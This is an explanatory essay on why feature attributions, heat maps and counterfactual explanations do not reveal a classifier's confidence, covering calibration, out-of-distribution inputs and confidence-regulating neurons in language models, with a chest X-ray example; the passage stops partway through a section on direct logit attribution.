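# Why explaining a model's prediction does not show its confidence, and how probability theory represents uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

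## What do explanations, confidence scores and out-of-distribution inputs mean?

A classifier is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody can tell why one made a prediction by reading the millions of numbers inside it. Methods from the research field of explainable AI show which parts of an input led the network to its answer, while methods from the field of uncertainty quantification estimate how likely that answer is to be wrong. Explanations and uncertainty estimates are easy to confuse because both can appear beside the answer and both look like reasons to trust it.

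Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to classify chest X-rays as collapsed lung, fluid around the lung, or normal. Its engineers trained the network on images from a handful of machines. The network then receives an image from a make of machine that the training data did not include. It returns the label "collapsed lung", a heat map with a bright patch over the upper right lung, and a score of 98%.

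The case is invented, but real software displays this kind of screen. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program, marks suspicious areas of a chest X-ray with a heat map and gives a percentage for each finding. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* describes it as FDA-approved. The program's makers trained it on 262,445 X-rays of adults. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports a trial of the same program on children.

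Someone looking at the hospital's screen may want to know why the classifier gave this answer, how likely the answer is to be right, and whether the training data included images of this kind. The heat map relates to the first question, the 98% is presented as the answer to the second, and nothing on the screen addresses the third. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of questions that users might ask about an AI system and tried it out in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. The bank separates "why" questions from those about performance and those about training data. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, add that explanations can be more or less reliable, so confidence in the explanation is separate from confidence in the label.

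### What an explanation contains

An explanation here is an account of which inputs, features or internal parts led a model to a given prediction. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of house prices, where lot size may contribute heavily to a predicted price and distance to a school only slightly. When the input is an image, the features are pixels or patches, and showing their numbers as colors over the image produces a saliency map, such as the heat map in the hospital case. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if their income had been $10,000 higher.

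None of these definitions includes the chance of error, and a saliency map can look the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and ran them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a different hospital system. They drew saliency maps with Grad-CAM, a standard method based on the gradients of the network's output. For one network, DenseNet-121, the map highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 cases where the network had confidently and correctly detected a collapsed lung. The network also confidently reported a collapse in 8 patients who had none, and the researchers could not tell those maps from the correct ones by eye. They suspect that the network had learned to associate a collapse with that location, because many collapses in the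 training data probably followed the insertion of a catheter on the right side.

This evidence is limited to 26 images, inspected only by eye. The other network, ResNet-50, produced more varied maps and only 4 confident false alarms. Still, the evidence is close to the hospital case, and a doctor who saw only the heat map could not have picked out the 8 mistakes.

Designers can make a heat map show confidence. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* describes a display in the Lunit software that colours a suspicious area red when the confidence score is high and blue when it is low, so the colour is only as reliable as the score.

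### From raw scores to "98%"

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each label, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$, its probability is

$p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$

Suppose the model gives the X-ray logits of 6 for collapsed lung, 1.5 for fluid and 1 for normal. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 98.2%, 1.1% and 0.7%. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to its predicted answer, here 98.2%.

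The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three leaves the 98% unchanged. They also always add up to 100% across the labels on the list. Because the formula leaves no probability for "none of these", an X-ray of a knee would still be assigned some mixture of collapsed lung, fluid and normal.

How far to trust a 98% confidence score depends on the classifier's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. Two classifiers, A and B, might each label 1,000 scans and report 98% confidence in every label. If A gets 980 right and B gets 800, A is calibrated and B is overconfident by 18 percentage points, even though both show the same score. Real classifiers report a range of confidences, so researchers group the answers into bins by confidence and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The expected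 calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A classifier with an 18-point gap on half its answers and no gap on the rest has an expected calibration error of 9 points.

Miscalibration in either direction causes problems. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical cancer-diagnosis system that passes a case to a doctor whenever it estimates the chance of error at more than 5%. An underconfident system would waste the doctor's time on cases it had diagnosed correctly, while an overconfident one would act on diagnoses the doctor should have checked.

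A well-calibrated program can still be useless. If 90 in 100 scans are normal, a program that ignores the image and always answers "normal, 90%" is perfectly calibrated. A low average calibration error also doesn't rule out confident mistakes. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-50 had a calibration error of only 2.2 points when detecting collapsed lungs at the new hospital, yet its average confidence on the answers it got wrong was 83%. Across both networks and both conditions in the study, average confidence on wrong answers ranged from 70% to 83%. The lowest possible confidence was 50%, because each prediction was a yes or a no. These mistakes had little effect on the calibration error because it is an average over all answers, and few answers were wrong.

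*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. It recommended a simple fix called temperature scaling, in which engineers divide all the logits by a constant, the temperature, chosen to fit a set of held-back examples. A temperature of 2 would turn the 98% above into 84% without changing the label. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less on shifted data than that of earlier classifiers. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared 420 models trained on eight tasks, several of them medical. Classifiers that started from a foundation model, a large network with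 broad prior training, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. But methods that improved calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data.

That trade-off is possible because calibration depends on both the model and the source of its inputs. If engineers find that predictions made with 98% confidence are correct 98% of the time, they have shown this only for scans from the hospitals they tested.

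### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A distribution here is the mix of images that a source produces, including how often each kind appears. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines two ways the distributions can differ. In covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, $P_{train}(x) \neq P_{test}(x)$, but the relation between image and label stays the same, $P_{train}(y|x) = P_{test}(y|x)$. In semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes that are not among the training labels.

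*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of medical tests built around this distinction. One of them uses a classifier that separates the brain scans of healthy people from those of Alzheimer's patients. The researchers created a covariate shift by withholding every scan from one Siemens scanner during training and then testing on them. They created a semantic shift by testing on scans of brains with stroke lesions. The classifier may still label a scan from the withheld scanner correctly, but both of its labels are wrong for a stroke patient, so any confidence in either is misplaced.

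By these definitions, the hospital's new X-ray machine introduces a covariate shift, and an X-ray that shows only a tumour would be a semantic shift. In practice, several changes can happen at once. Roschewitz and colleagues report that the scanners, the patients and the frequency of disease all differ in their chest X-ray test, which draws on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

Researchers disagree about whether images from a new scanner should count as OOD. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most of the field uses the term only for semantic shift (new classes), though some work also includes covariate shift (familiar classes that look different). *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) holds that a good system should flag new classes but still handle familiar classes in a new style. Gutbrod and colleagues object that this is too demanding in medicine, where training data are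 scarce and privacy rules restrict access to them. If a classifier cannot learn to handle images from a new scanner, the next best option is to flag them.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports that real changes of mammography scanner substantially reduced performance, although classical stress tests had predicted almost no drop. For a system that reads scans, it therefore seems right to treat images from an unfamiliar scanner as out-of-distribution, and to specify "covariate shift" or "semantic shift" where the difference matters.

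### Two sources of doubt

The 98% leaves 2% for error, which can have different sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. Each reading differs slightly, and taking more readings doesn't make them less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge. A network trained on a hundred pictures of dogs and one of a cat will do badly on cats, and more pictures of cats would help.

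In the X-ray case, a faint line on a blurred image that experienced radiologists disagree about is a source of aleatoric uncertainty. A thousand more images with the same blur would not resolve their disagreement. The unfamiliar machine is a source of epistemic uncertainty, and a few hundred labelled images from that machine might remove most of it. The boundary between the two types depends on what we treat as fixed. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a more reliable clinical test can reduce uncertainty that more results from the old test would not.

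They also note that almost any classifier with a softmax layer can represent aleatoric uncertainty, but few models can represent epistemic uncertainty. Those that do typically compare or average the predictions of many plausible networks. So a softmax output of 98% may reasonably reflect how ambiguous such an image would be at the training hospital, but leave out the uncertainty that the new machine introduces.

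### Measuring whether a detector works

An OOD detector scores how familiar each input looks and rejects inputs whose scores fall below a threshold. The simplest score is the softmax confidence. A high threshold rejects many familiar scans, and a low one lets unfamiliar scans through, so researchers need measures to compare detectors.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen ID input as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. A perfect detector scores 100% and a coin toss 50%. The same measure, often shortened to AUC, also describes how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones. DenseNet-121's AUC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.935 to 0.810 when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the other hospital's data.

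The false positive rate at 95%, or FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower is better. On Gutbrod and colleagues' three medical benchmarks, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 53% and an average FPR@95 of 92% on the harder kind of OOD images, those that resemble the training data.

Confidence is sometimes even higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In one of the benchmarks, on surgical instruments, the classifier's average confidence when it answered "grasper" was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs.

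### The proposal to show uncertainty beside explanations

The idea that users need a confidence score as well as an explanation comes partly from interviews with clinicians. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians in intensive and emergency care at a Toronto children's hospital. The clinicians saw a certainty score as a kind of explanation that complements the model's output. Already tired of false alarms, they suggested that a system should report only results with very high certainty.

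A year later the idea became a recommendation. The Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies and civil society groups, worked with researchers to hold a one-day workshop for 33 participants from five countries. Fifteen developed machine learning systems, nine were policymakers, six were legal experts and three were designers. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) summarised the discussion in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* and devoted one part of the summary to uncertainty alongside explanations. That part contains the three claims that later research has tested.

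According to the workshop report, existing explanation methods point to important features, influential training examples or counterfactuals, but leave out how uncertain the prediction is. A second claim is that this omission matters most for out-of-distribution inputs, because the class probabilities from most classifiers are unreliable for data unlike the training set. A third is that good probabilities would help people make decisions. A participant from a healthcare organisation explained that some diseases are better understood than others, so clinicians need to know how far to trust a suggested diagnosis. The participant added that clinicians should ideally set their own threshold for when a model may predict a rare disease.

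The workshop ran no experiments. It supported the first two claims with earlier papers, and the third with what participants had seen at work and the hope that clinicians would combine a probability with their own expertise. Valdenegro-Toro has since brought the recommendation into his teaching, telling students that a trustworthy model should both explain its decisions and express its confidence in them.

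The proposal has a problem: the doctor with the scan from the unfamiliar machine needs a probability most, but the usual probability is least reliable for that scan. The workshop report partly addresses this by recommending that developers calibrate probabilities before showing them. But developers can calibrate only on data they have. Zhang and colleagues applied temperature scaling using 202 images from the training source. Both networks were slightly underconfident on those images, so the correction raised their confidence. At the new hospital, average confidence on wrong answers then rose for both networks and both conditions, in one case from 72% to 76%.

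## Why does an explanation of a prediction leave out how sure the model is?

The saliency maps that Zhang and colleagues compared looked alike for true and false alarms. Even without a weakness in Grad-CAM or in the one network that produced those maps, we could expect this result, because a feature attribution is calculated from the function that turns a model's inputs into outputs, and that function contains no record of how much evidence supports it.

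### One function, two amounts of evidence

The argument runs as follows:

1. A standard attribution depends only on the model's prediction function, meaning the rule that assigns an output to every possible input, and on the reference inputs chosen for comparison.
2. Two models can have the same prediction function even though the data support one of them much better than the other.
3. With the same reference inputs, the two models then have identical attributions for every prediction, while the uncertainty about their predictions differs.

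Designers of attribution methods want attributions to depend only on the function a network computes. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They hold that such networks should always get identical attributions, a requirement they name implementation invariance. They see no reason for an explanation to change when training starts from a different random point and arrives at different parameter values for the same function.

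Different evidence can produce the same function. Suppose two estate agents each fit a straight line that predicts a house's price from its floor area. One uses 10 past sales and the other uses 1,000, but both get the same line, which rises by $3,000 per square metre. For a house 40 square metres larger than average, both lines attribute 40 × $3,000 = $120,000 of the predicted price to the extra floor area.

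Now suppose that prices scatter around the line with a standard deviation of $50,000, and floor areas vary with a standard deviation of 20 square metres. The standard error of the slope, which measures how far off the estimate typically is, is about $50{,}000 / (20\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ sales. That is $790 per square metre for the first agent and $79 for the second, so the $120,000 is uncertain by about $32,000 and $3,000 respectively. The $120,000 figure itself doesn't show this epistemic uncertainty.

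In *Explaining the Uncertain*, Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) prove a related result for Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a model that assigns probabilities to many possible functions instead of choosing one. Its mean function gives the predictions, and its covariance function describes how widely the possible functions spread around the mean. The expected attribution to each feature depends only on the mean function, so two Gaussian processes with the same mean and very different spreads get the same expected attributions. Their method also reports the covariance, which puts error bars on the explanation. An ordinary network has no covariance function to calculate these error bars from.

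Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score backwards through the network, violate implementation invariance, meaning they can produce different attributions for networks that give the same output for every input. These differences don't indicate the model's confidence, because they come from how engineers built the network and have no systematic connection to how much data it learned from.

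Some explanation methods don't even reflect all of the function the model computes. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) replaced the learned weights of VGG-16, an image classifier, with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Guided backpropagation and several related methods produced nearly the same maps after the higher layers were random. Explanations in terms of a network's internal parts might reveal more about confidence, since some neurons in language models mainly adjust it.

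### How Shapley values divide a prediction

A popular attribution, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a prediction, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings.

The calculation needs a payoff for every subset $S$ of the features. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give the common choice. It is the average output of the model $f$ when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the others vary as they do in the data:

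$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$

If there are $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)]$

The square brackets contain the amount that feature $j$ adds to the payoff when the features in $S$ are already present. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before $j$. So the formula gives the average amount that $j$ adds when the features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

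Shapley values always sum to the model's output minus a baseline, $\phi_0$, which is the average output over the data:

$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j$

Suppose a model gives patients a 10% probability of flu on average. Knowing only that a patient has a fever raises the average output to 40%, knowing only about a cough raises it to 20%, and knowing both raises it to 90%. Fever adds 30 points if it is considered first and 70 if it is considered after the cough, so its Shapley value is the average, 50 points. Cough adds 10 or 50 points, so its value is 30. The baseline and the two contributions add up to 10 + 50 + 30 = 90%.

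Other methods divide the same kind of total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which moves in a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the first input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

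Whichever rule is used, the calculation uses nothing about the model except $f$. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) makes the same point about LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of an input. LIME uses point predictions and leaves out the model's uncertainty, so an explanation of a very uncertain prediction may give users a false sense of confidence.

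### A feature that sets only the spread

More data would reduce the uncertainty of the estate agent with 10 sales, but Shapley values can also leave out aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the model has learned everything there is to learn. Watson and colleagues show this with a small example in which two features, $X$ and $Z$, each take random values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome $Y$ follows a normal distribution with mean $X$ and variance $Z^2$, so $X$ sets its centre and $Z$ alone sets its width.

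The best prediction of the average outcome is $f = X$. The payoff is 0.5 when no features are known or only $Z$ is known, and $x$ whenever $X$ is known. So the Shapley value of $X$ is $x - 0.5$, and that of $Z$ is always zero.

For an input with $x = 0.9$, the explanation adds 0.4 for $X$ and nothing for $Z$ to the baseline of 0.5, giving a prediction of 0.9. If $z$ is 0.05, 95% of outcomes fall between about 0.80 and 1.00. If $z$ is 0.95, the same range runs from about −0.96 to 2.76, which makes the prediction nearly worthless. The explanation is the same in both cases. Someone who used it to decide which features matter might stop recording $Z$, and would then be unable to tell the good predictions from the bad ones. Watson and colleagues then compute Shapley values for entropy instead, and these do give credit to $Z$.

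### Adding the contributions back up

A defender of attributions can answer that this example relies on a model that predicts only an average, whereas a classifier predicts probabilities. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so explaining $p$ also explains the spread. Anyone with the full list of contributions can also use the sum rule to work out how confident the model is.

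This is easiest to see with log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. For a classifier with two labels, the log-odds are the difference between the labels' logits. Suppose the baseline log-odds are 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%, and three features contribute 2.2, 1.1 and −0.3. The contributions sum to 3, so the prediction's log-odds are 3 and its probability is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 95%. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this sum rule, called completeness, gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning.

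The objection is correct that a complete attribution of this kind contains the model's confidence. But the 95% is only the model's own score, which a user could already see on the screen. If two networks have the same prediction function, each network's contributions will sum to 3 whether it was trained on 40 scans or 40,000.

The sum doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated either. Suppose engineers apply temperature scaling with a temperature of 2. The model's confidence falls to 82%, and the contributions halve to 1.1, 0.55 and −0.15. The contributions keep their order and relative sizes, and both the original and the halved contributions add up to their respective scores. Only a comparison with labelled cases can show which score is closer to the truth.

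Some explanations depend on the model's confidence being sensible. *Leave-one-out* attribution, for example, removes a word from a text and records how far the model's confidence falls. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) points out that the quality of such explanations therefore depends on confidence scores, which can far exceed the network's accuracy.

Heat maps often lose the score as well, because software rescales the values before it colours them in. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the formula for a common method, min–max normalisation, which turns each value $u_n$ into

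$\tilde{u}_n = (u_n - u_{min}) / (u_{max} - u_{min})$

Suppose three patches of an image contribute 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 to the log-odds. They sum to 3, so with a baseline of 0 the model's confidence is 95%. In another image, patches in the same positions contribute 0.02, 0.10 and 0.18, which sum to 0.3 and give a confidence of 57%. If each set is normalised to run from 0 to 1, both become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the two heat maps are identical.

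Leaving out the normalisation wouldn't always solve the problem. A plain gradient map shows how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The slope of a probability with respect to its log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% confidence and about 0.02 at 98%. Other things being equal, a gradient map of the probability is therefore about 13 times fainter at 98% confidence than at 50%.

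### Traces of uncertainty in attributions

The shared-function argument proves that attributions do not determine uncertainty, but the two could still be correlated. Networks trained on different data will rarely compute exactly the same function, and their attributions might differ in ways that reflect their uncertainty.

In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) found that higher epistemic uncertainty correlated with less stable explanations. They trained random forests, which are models made of many decision trees, on data about wine, beans and rice, and measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the trees disagreed. When they added noise to the inputs, the ranking of the features changed most for predictions with high epistemic uncertainty. In a test on photographs of tomato leaves, heat maps for low-uncertainty predictions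 highlighted veins or diseased spots, while those for high-uncertainty predictions were diffuse even without added noise.

So a scattered heat map may be a warning sign. But the leaf comparison relies on a few images judged by eye, and the researchers calculated the uncertainty separately from the explanations. They propose using the uncertainty to decide which explanations are worth producing.

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tried to predict from attributions whether a model was right. They gave a question-answering model kinds of questions it had not trained on. For each answer, they added up the LIME attributions by type of word, such as all the proper nouns in the question. They trained a second program to judge from these totals whether the answer was correct.

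On questions where someone had added a misleading sentence to the passage, the second program was right 70.3% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a version that had the same information about word types but no attributions. On two other collections of questions, the improvement was only about one percentage point. Attributions therefore contain a usable signal, but the program needed 500 labelled examples from each new collection to learn to use it, and a doctor looking at a scan from an unfamiliar machine has no such examples.

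*GAIA* (2023) reports that the gradients Grad-CAM uses to build its maps contain more noisy outliers on OOD images than on familiar ones. These differences appear in separate channels inside the network. A detector with access to the network can use them, but they may not be visible in the finished map because Grad-CAM adds the channels together.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes attribution-based confidence, a method that uses attributions to choose altered copies of an input and then checks whether the prediction stays the same. The confidence comes from these extra predictions, and the attributions only guide the choice of copies. In the templates, a monitor is also expected to need a separate guard for the system's environment.

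### Distance to the decision boundary

Counterfactual explanations look more promising, because the size of the smallest change that would flip the model's answer might serve as a measure of confidence. A loan refusal was close if an extra $200 of income would have reversed it, and clear-cut if that would have taken another $50,000.

This size is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one label to another. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, approximate it as

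$d(z) \approx |g(z)| / \lVert \nabla g(z) \rVert$

Here $z$ is the network's internal representation of the input, $g$ is the gap between the two highest logits, and the denominator measures how steeply that gap changes as $z$ moves. In a two-label classifier, a gap of 3 always means 95% confidence. But the boundary is 6 units away if the gap changes by 0.5 per unit of movement, and 1 unit away if it changes by 3 per unit.

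The distance supplements the score by showing how much change the answer can withstand, which is useful to someone who knows how accurate the measurements are. But *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that the distance to the nearest counterfactual isn't enough to judge this robustness. Suppose two patients are equally far from the boundary, and only a change in blood pressure would flip either diagnosis. If a faulty cuff makes one patient's reading less precise, that patient's diagnosis is less secure.

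Like an attribution, the distance does not show how much evidence supports a prediction. Both terms in the formula come from the prediction function, so two models with the same function have the same distances, however much data each learned from. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) also proves that a model has low confidence only near its decision boundaries and high confidence everywhere else. An X-ray of a knee could be far from the boundary between "collapsed lung" and "normal", and it would then get high confidence and a distant counterfactual.

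Gemou and colleagues therefore measure support from the data separately, as the distance from the input to the 20th-nearest example of the label the answer would flip to. This requires reference examples, which the prediction function does not contain. Using both this distance and the distance to the boundary, they could predict the success of a counterfactual search better than with boundary distance alone.

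They also found large differences between models that perform almost equally well. They ran the same limited search on each model and recorded how often the search changed the label. For chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "normal", two models whose accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point differed by 27 points in how often the label changed. For handwritten digits, the difference was 65 points. Scale may explain part of this, because distances in two networks' internal representations are not necessarily comparable.

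In a further experiment, the researchers kept the representation fixed and retrained only the final layer, so that doubt does not apply. Changing the strength of the penalty on large weights moved the decision boundary and changed how often the search for a counterfactual succeeded, while accuracy stayed nearly the same. A distant counterfactual may therefore reflect an engineer's training settings as much as the strength of the evidence for the prediction.

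### Heat maps for competing answers

Softmax confidence depends only on differences between logits, so to convey it, a heat map would have to show what favours the top answer over the others. But many heat maps look much the same whichever answer they are meant to explain.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heat maps, one of the evidence for a husky and one of the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. Rudin suggests that this happens often because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and notes that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label. The maps for all the labels could be identical even if the model were always wrong.

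Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how common the problem is in four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each network, they sampled 1,000 images and kept those it labelled correctly. For each image, they drew one heat map for the network's top answer and another for its second choice, took the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map, and measured how many of these pixels the two maps shared.

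If the pixels were chosen at random, about 5% would overlap. The researchers set a far more lenient standard, under which a method passed if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. They applied it to Grad-CAM and four related methods:

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
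| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |

Ten of the 20 combinations failed, nine of them with a p-value that rounded to 1. This suggests that the overlap in those nine was typically above half, rather than too variable to judge. DenseNet passed with every method when the researchers built the maps from its last convolutional layer, but only with Score-CAM when they used the normalisation layer that follows.

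Williamson and colleagues' own method, also called CASE, reduces this overlap by removing the part of the signal that the chosen label shares with the three labels most often confused with it. It passed on all four networks and both DenseNet layers. Its maps better show where the evidence for one answer differs from the evidence for another, but they don't show how strong that evidence is.

Some overlap is also reasonable. If a network's top two answers are both dog breeds, the evidence for each should lie on the dog. Removing the highlighted pixels did lower the networks' confidence in the predicted label, by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the method and network. The study covers only convolutional networks and ordinary photographs, so its failure rate may not carry over to newer kinds of network or to medical scans.

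Heat maps can look normal even when the network has never seen anything like the input. Adebayo and colleagues drew heat maps for small pictures of clothing, first with a network trained on such pictures and then with networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The integrated-gradients maps from the other networks scored between 0.67 and 0.70 for visual similarity to the clothing network's maps, on a measure where identical images score 1. However, their rankings of the pixels by importance had almost no correlation with the clothing network's rankings. A computer with both maps could easily tell them apart, but a person who saw only the map from one of the other networks might find nothing wrong with it.

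Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a dog-breed classifier, and showed them the images, predicted labels and heat maps. When the images showed breeds the classifier had not learned, participants advised against selling it, but they did so because the labels were wrong. The researchers caution that people might behave differently on a task where they lack the expertise to check the labels.

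## How is confidence set inside a language model, and do its explanations show it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. It is in effect a classifier with tens of thousands of labels, and it turns logits into probabilities with the same softmax function. Researchers have found neurons inside language models that adjust the confidence of a prediction, mostly without changing the prediction. A user can also ask a language model to explain its answer and state how sure it is, which isn't possible with a chest X-ray classifier.

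### How a neuron can lower confidence without changing the answer

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how some of these neurons operate. The mechanism involves three parts of the network:

- **The residual stream** is a list of numbers that the network keeps for each token, and every layer adds something to it. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 numbers, which together define an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions.
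- **The final LayerNorm** rescales this arrow after the last layer. It subtracts the average of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so the arrow always ends up about the same length.
- **The unembedding** is a matrix that converts the rescaled arrow into one logit for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

The unembedding in GPT-2 Small almost ignores about a dozen of the 768 directions, so anything that a neuron adds in those directions has nearly no direct effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons add to the stream almost exclusively there. They affect the prediction as follows:

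1. The neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding almost ignores.
2. The arrow becomes longer.
3. LayerNorm divides by a larger standard deviation, which shrinks the part of the arrow that the unembedding does use.
4. All the logits shrink by about the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the probabilities become more even.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. For probabilities $p_k$, it is

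$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

Suppose the useful part of the arrow has length 3, and only three tokens are plausible. Their logits are 6, 1.5 and 1, as in the X-ray example, so the model's confidence is 98%. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the useful part. The whole arrow now has length 5, by Pythagoras' theorem, and LayerNorm shrinks the useful part to three fifths of its former size. The logits become 3.6, 0.9 and 0.6, so confidence falls to 90% and entropy rises from 0.10 to 0.41 nats.

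Temperature scaling with a temperature of 5/3 would do the same. But engineers choose one temperature for all inputs, whereas the neuron's activity varies from token to token.

### Testing the mechanism

Other researchers had already noticed these neurons because their output weights are unusually large yet barely affect the logits. Training penalises large weights, so the neurons were probably doing something useful.

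Stolfo and colleagues tested whether these neurons work through LayerNorm. They replaced a neuron's activity with its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, which is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. They then repeated the calculation with LayerNorm's divisor frozen at its original value. If a neuron works by changing the divisor, freezing the divisor should remove most of the change in loss.

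One experiment compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons, on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it made a substantial difference for the entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of their effect.

The researchers also found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

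One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to act as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is correct, but prevents very large losses when a confident prediction is wrong. Its effect is strongest in repeated text, where the model can predict the next token by copying. When the model was given the same 100 tokens twice in a row and the neuron was kept from becoming more active during the repeat, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. For natural repetitions in web text, it fell by up to 20%.

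Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which adjust confidence without LayerNorm. Even when the context gives no clue to the next token, common tokens are likelier than rare ones. In Pythia 410M, whose training data are public, less confident predictions were closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in those data. Token frequency neurons move predictions towards or away from these frequencies by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One of them lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens. This works because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

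### Why direct logit attribution misses entropy neurons

Direct logit attribution is a common way to explain why a language model chose a token. It applies the unembedding to what each internal component added to the residual stream and reports the result as that component's contribution to each logit. It uses the LayerNorm divisor recorded when the model made the prediction.

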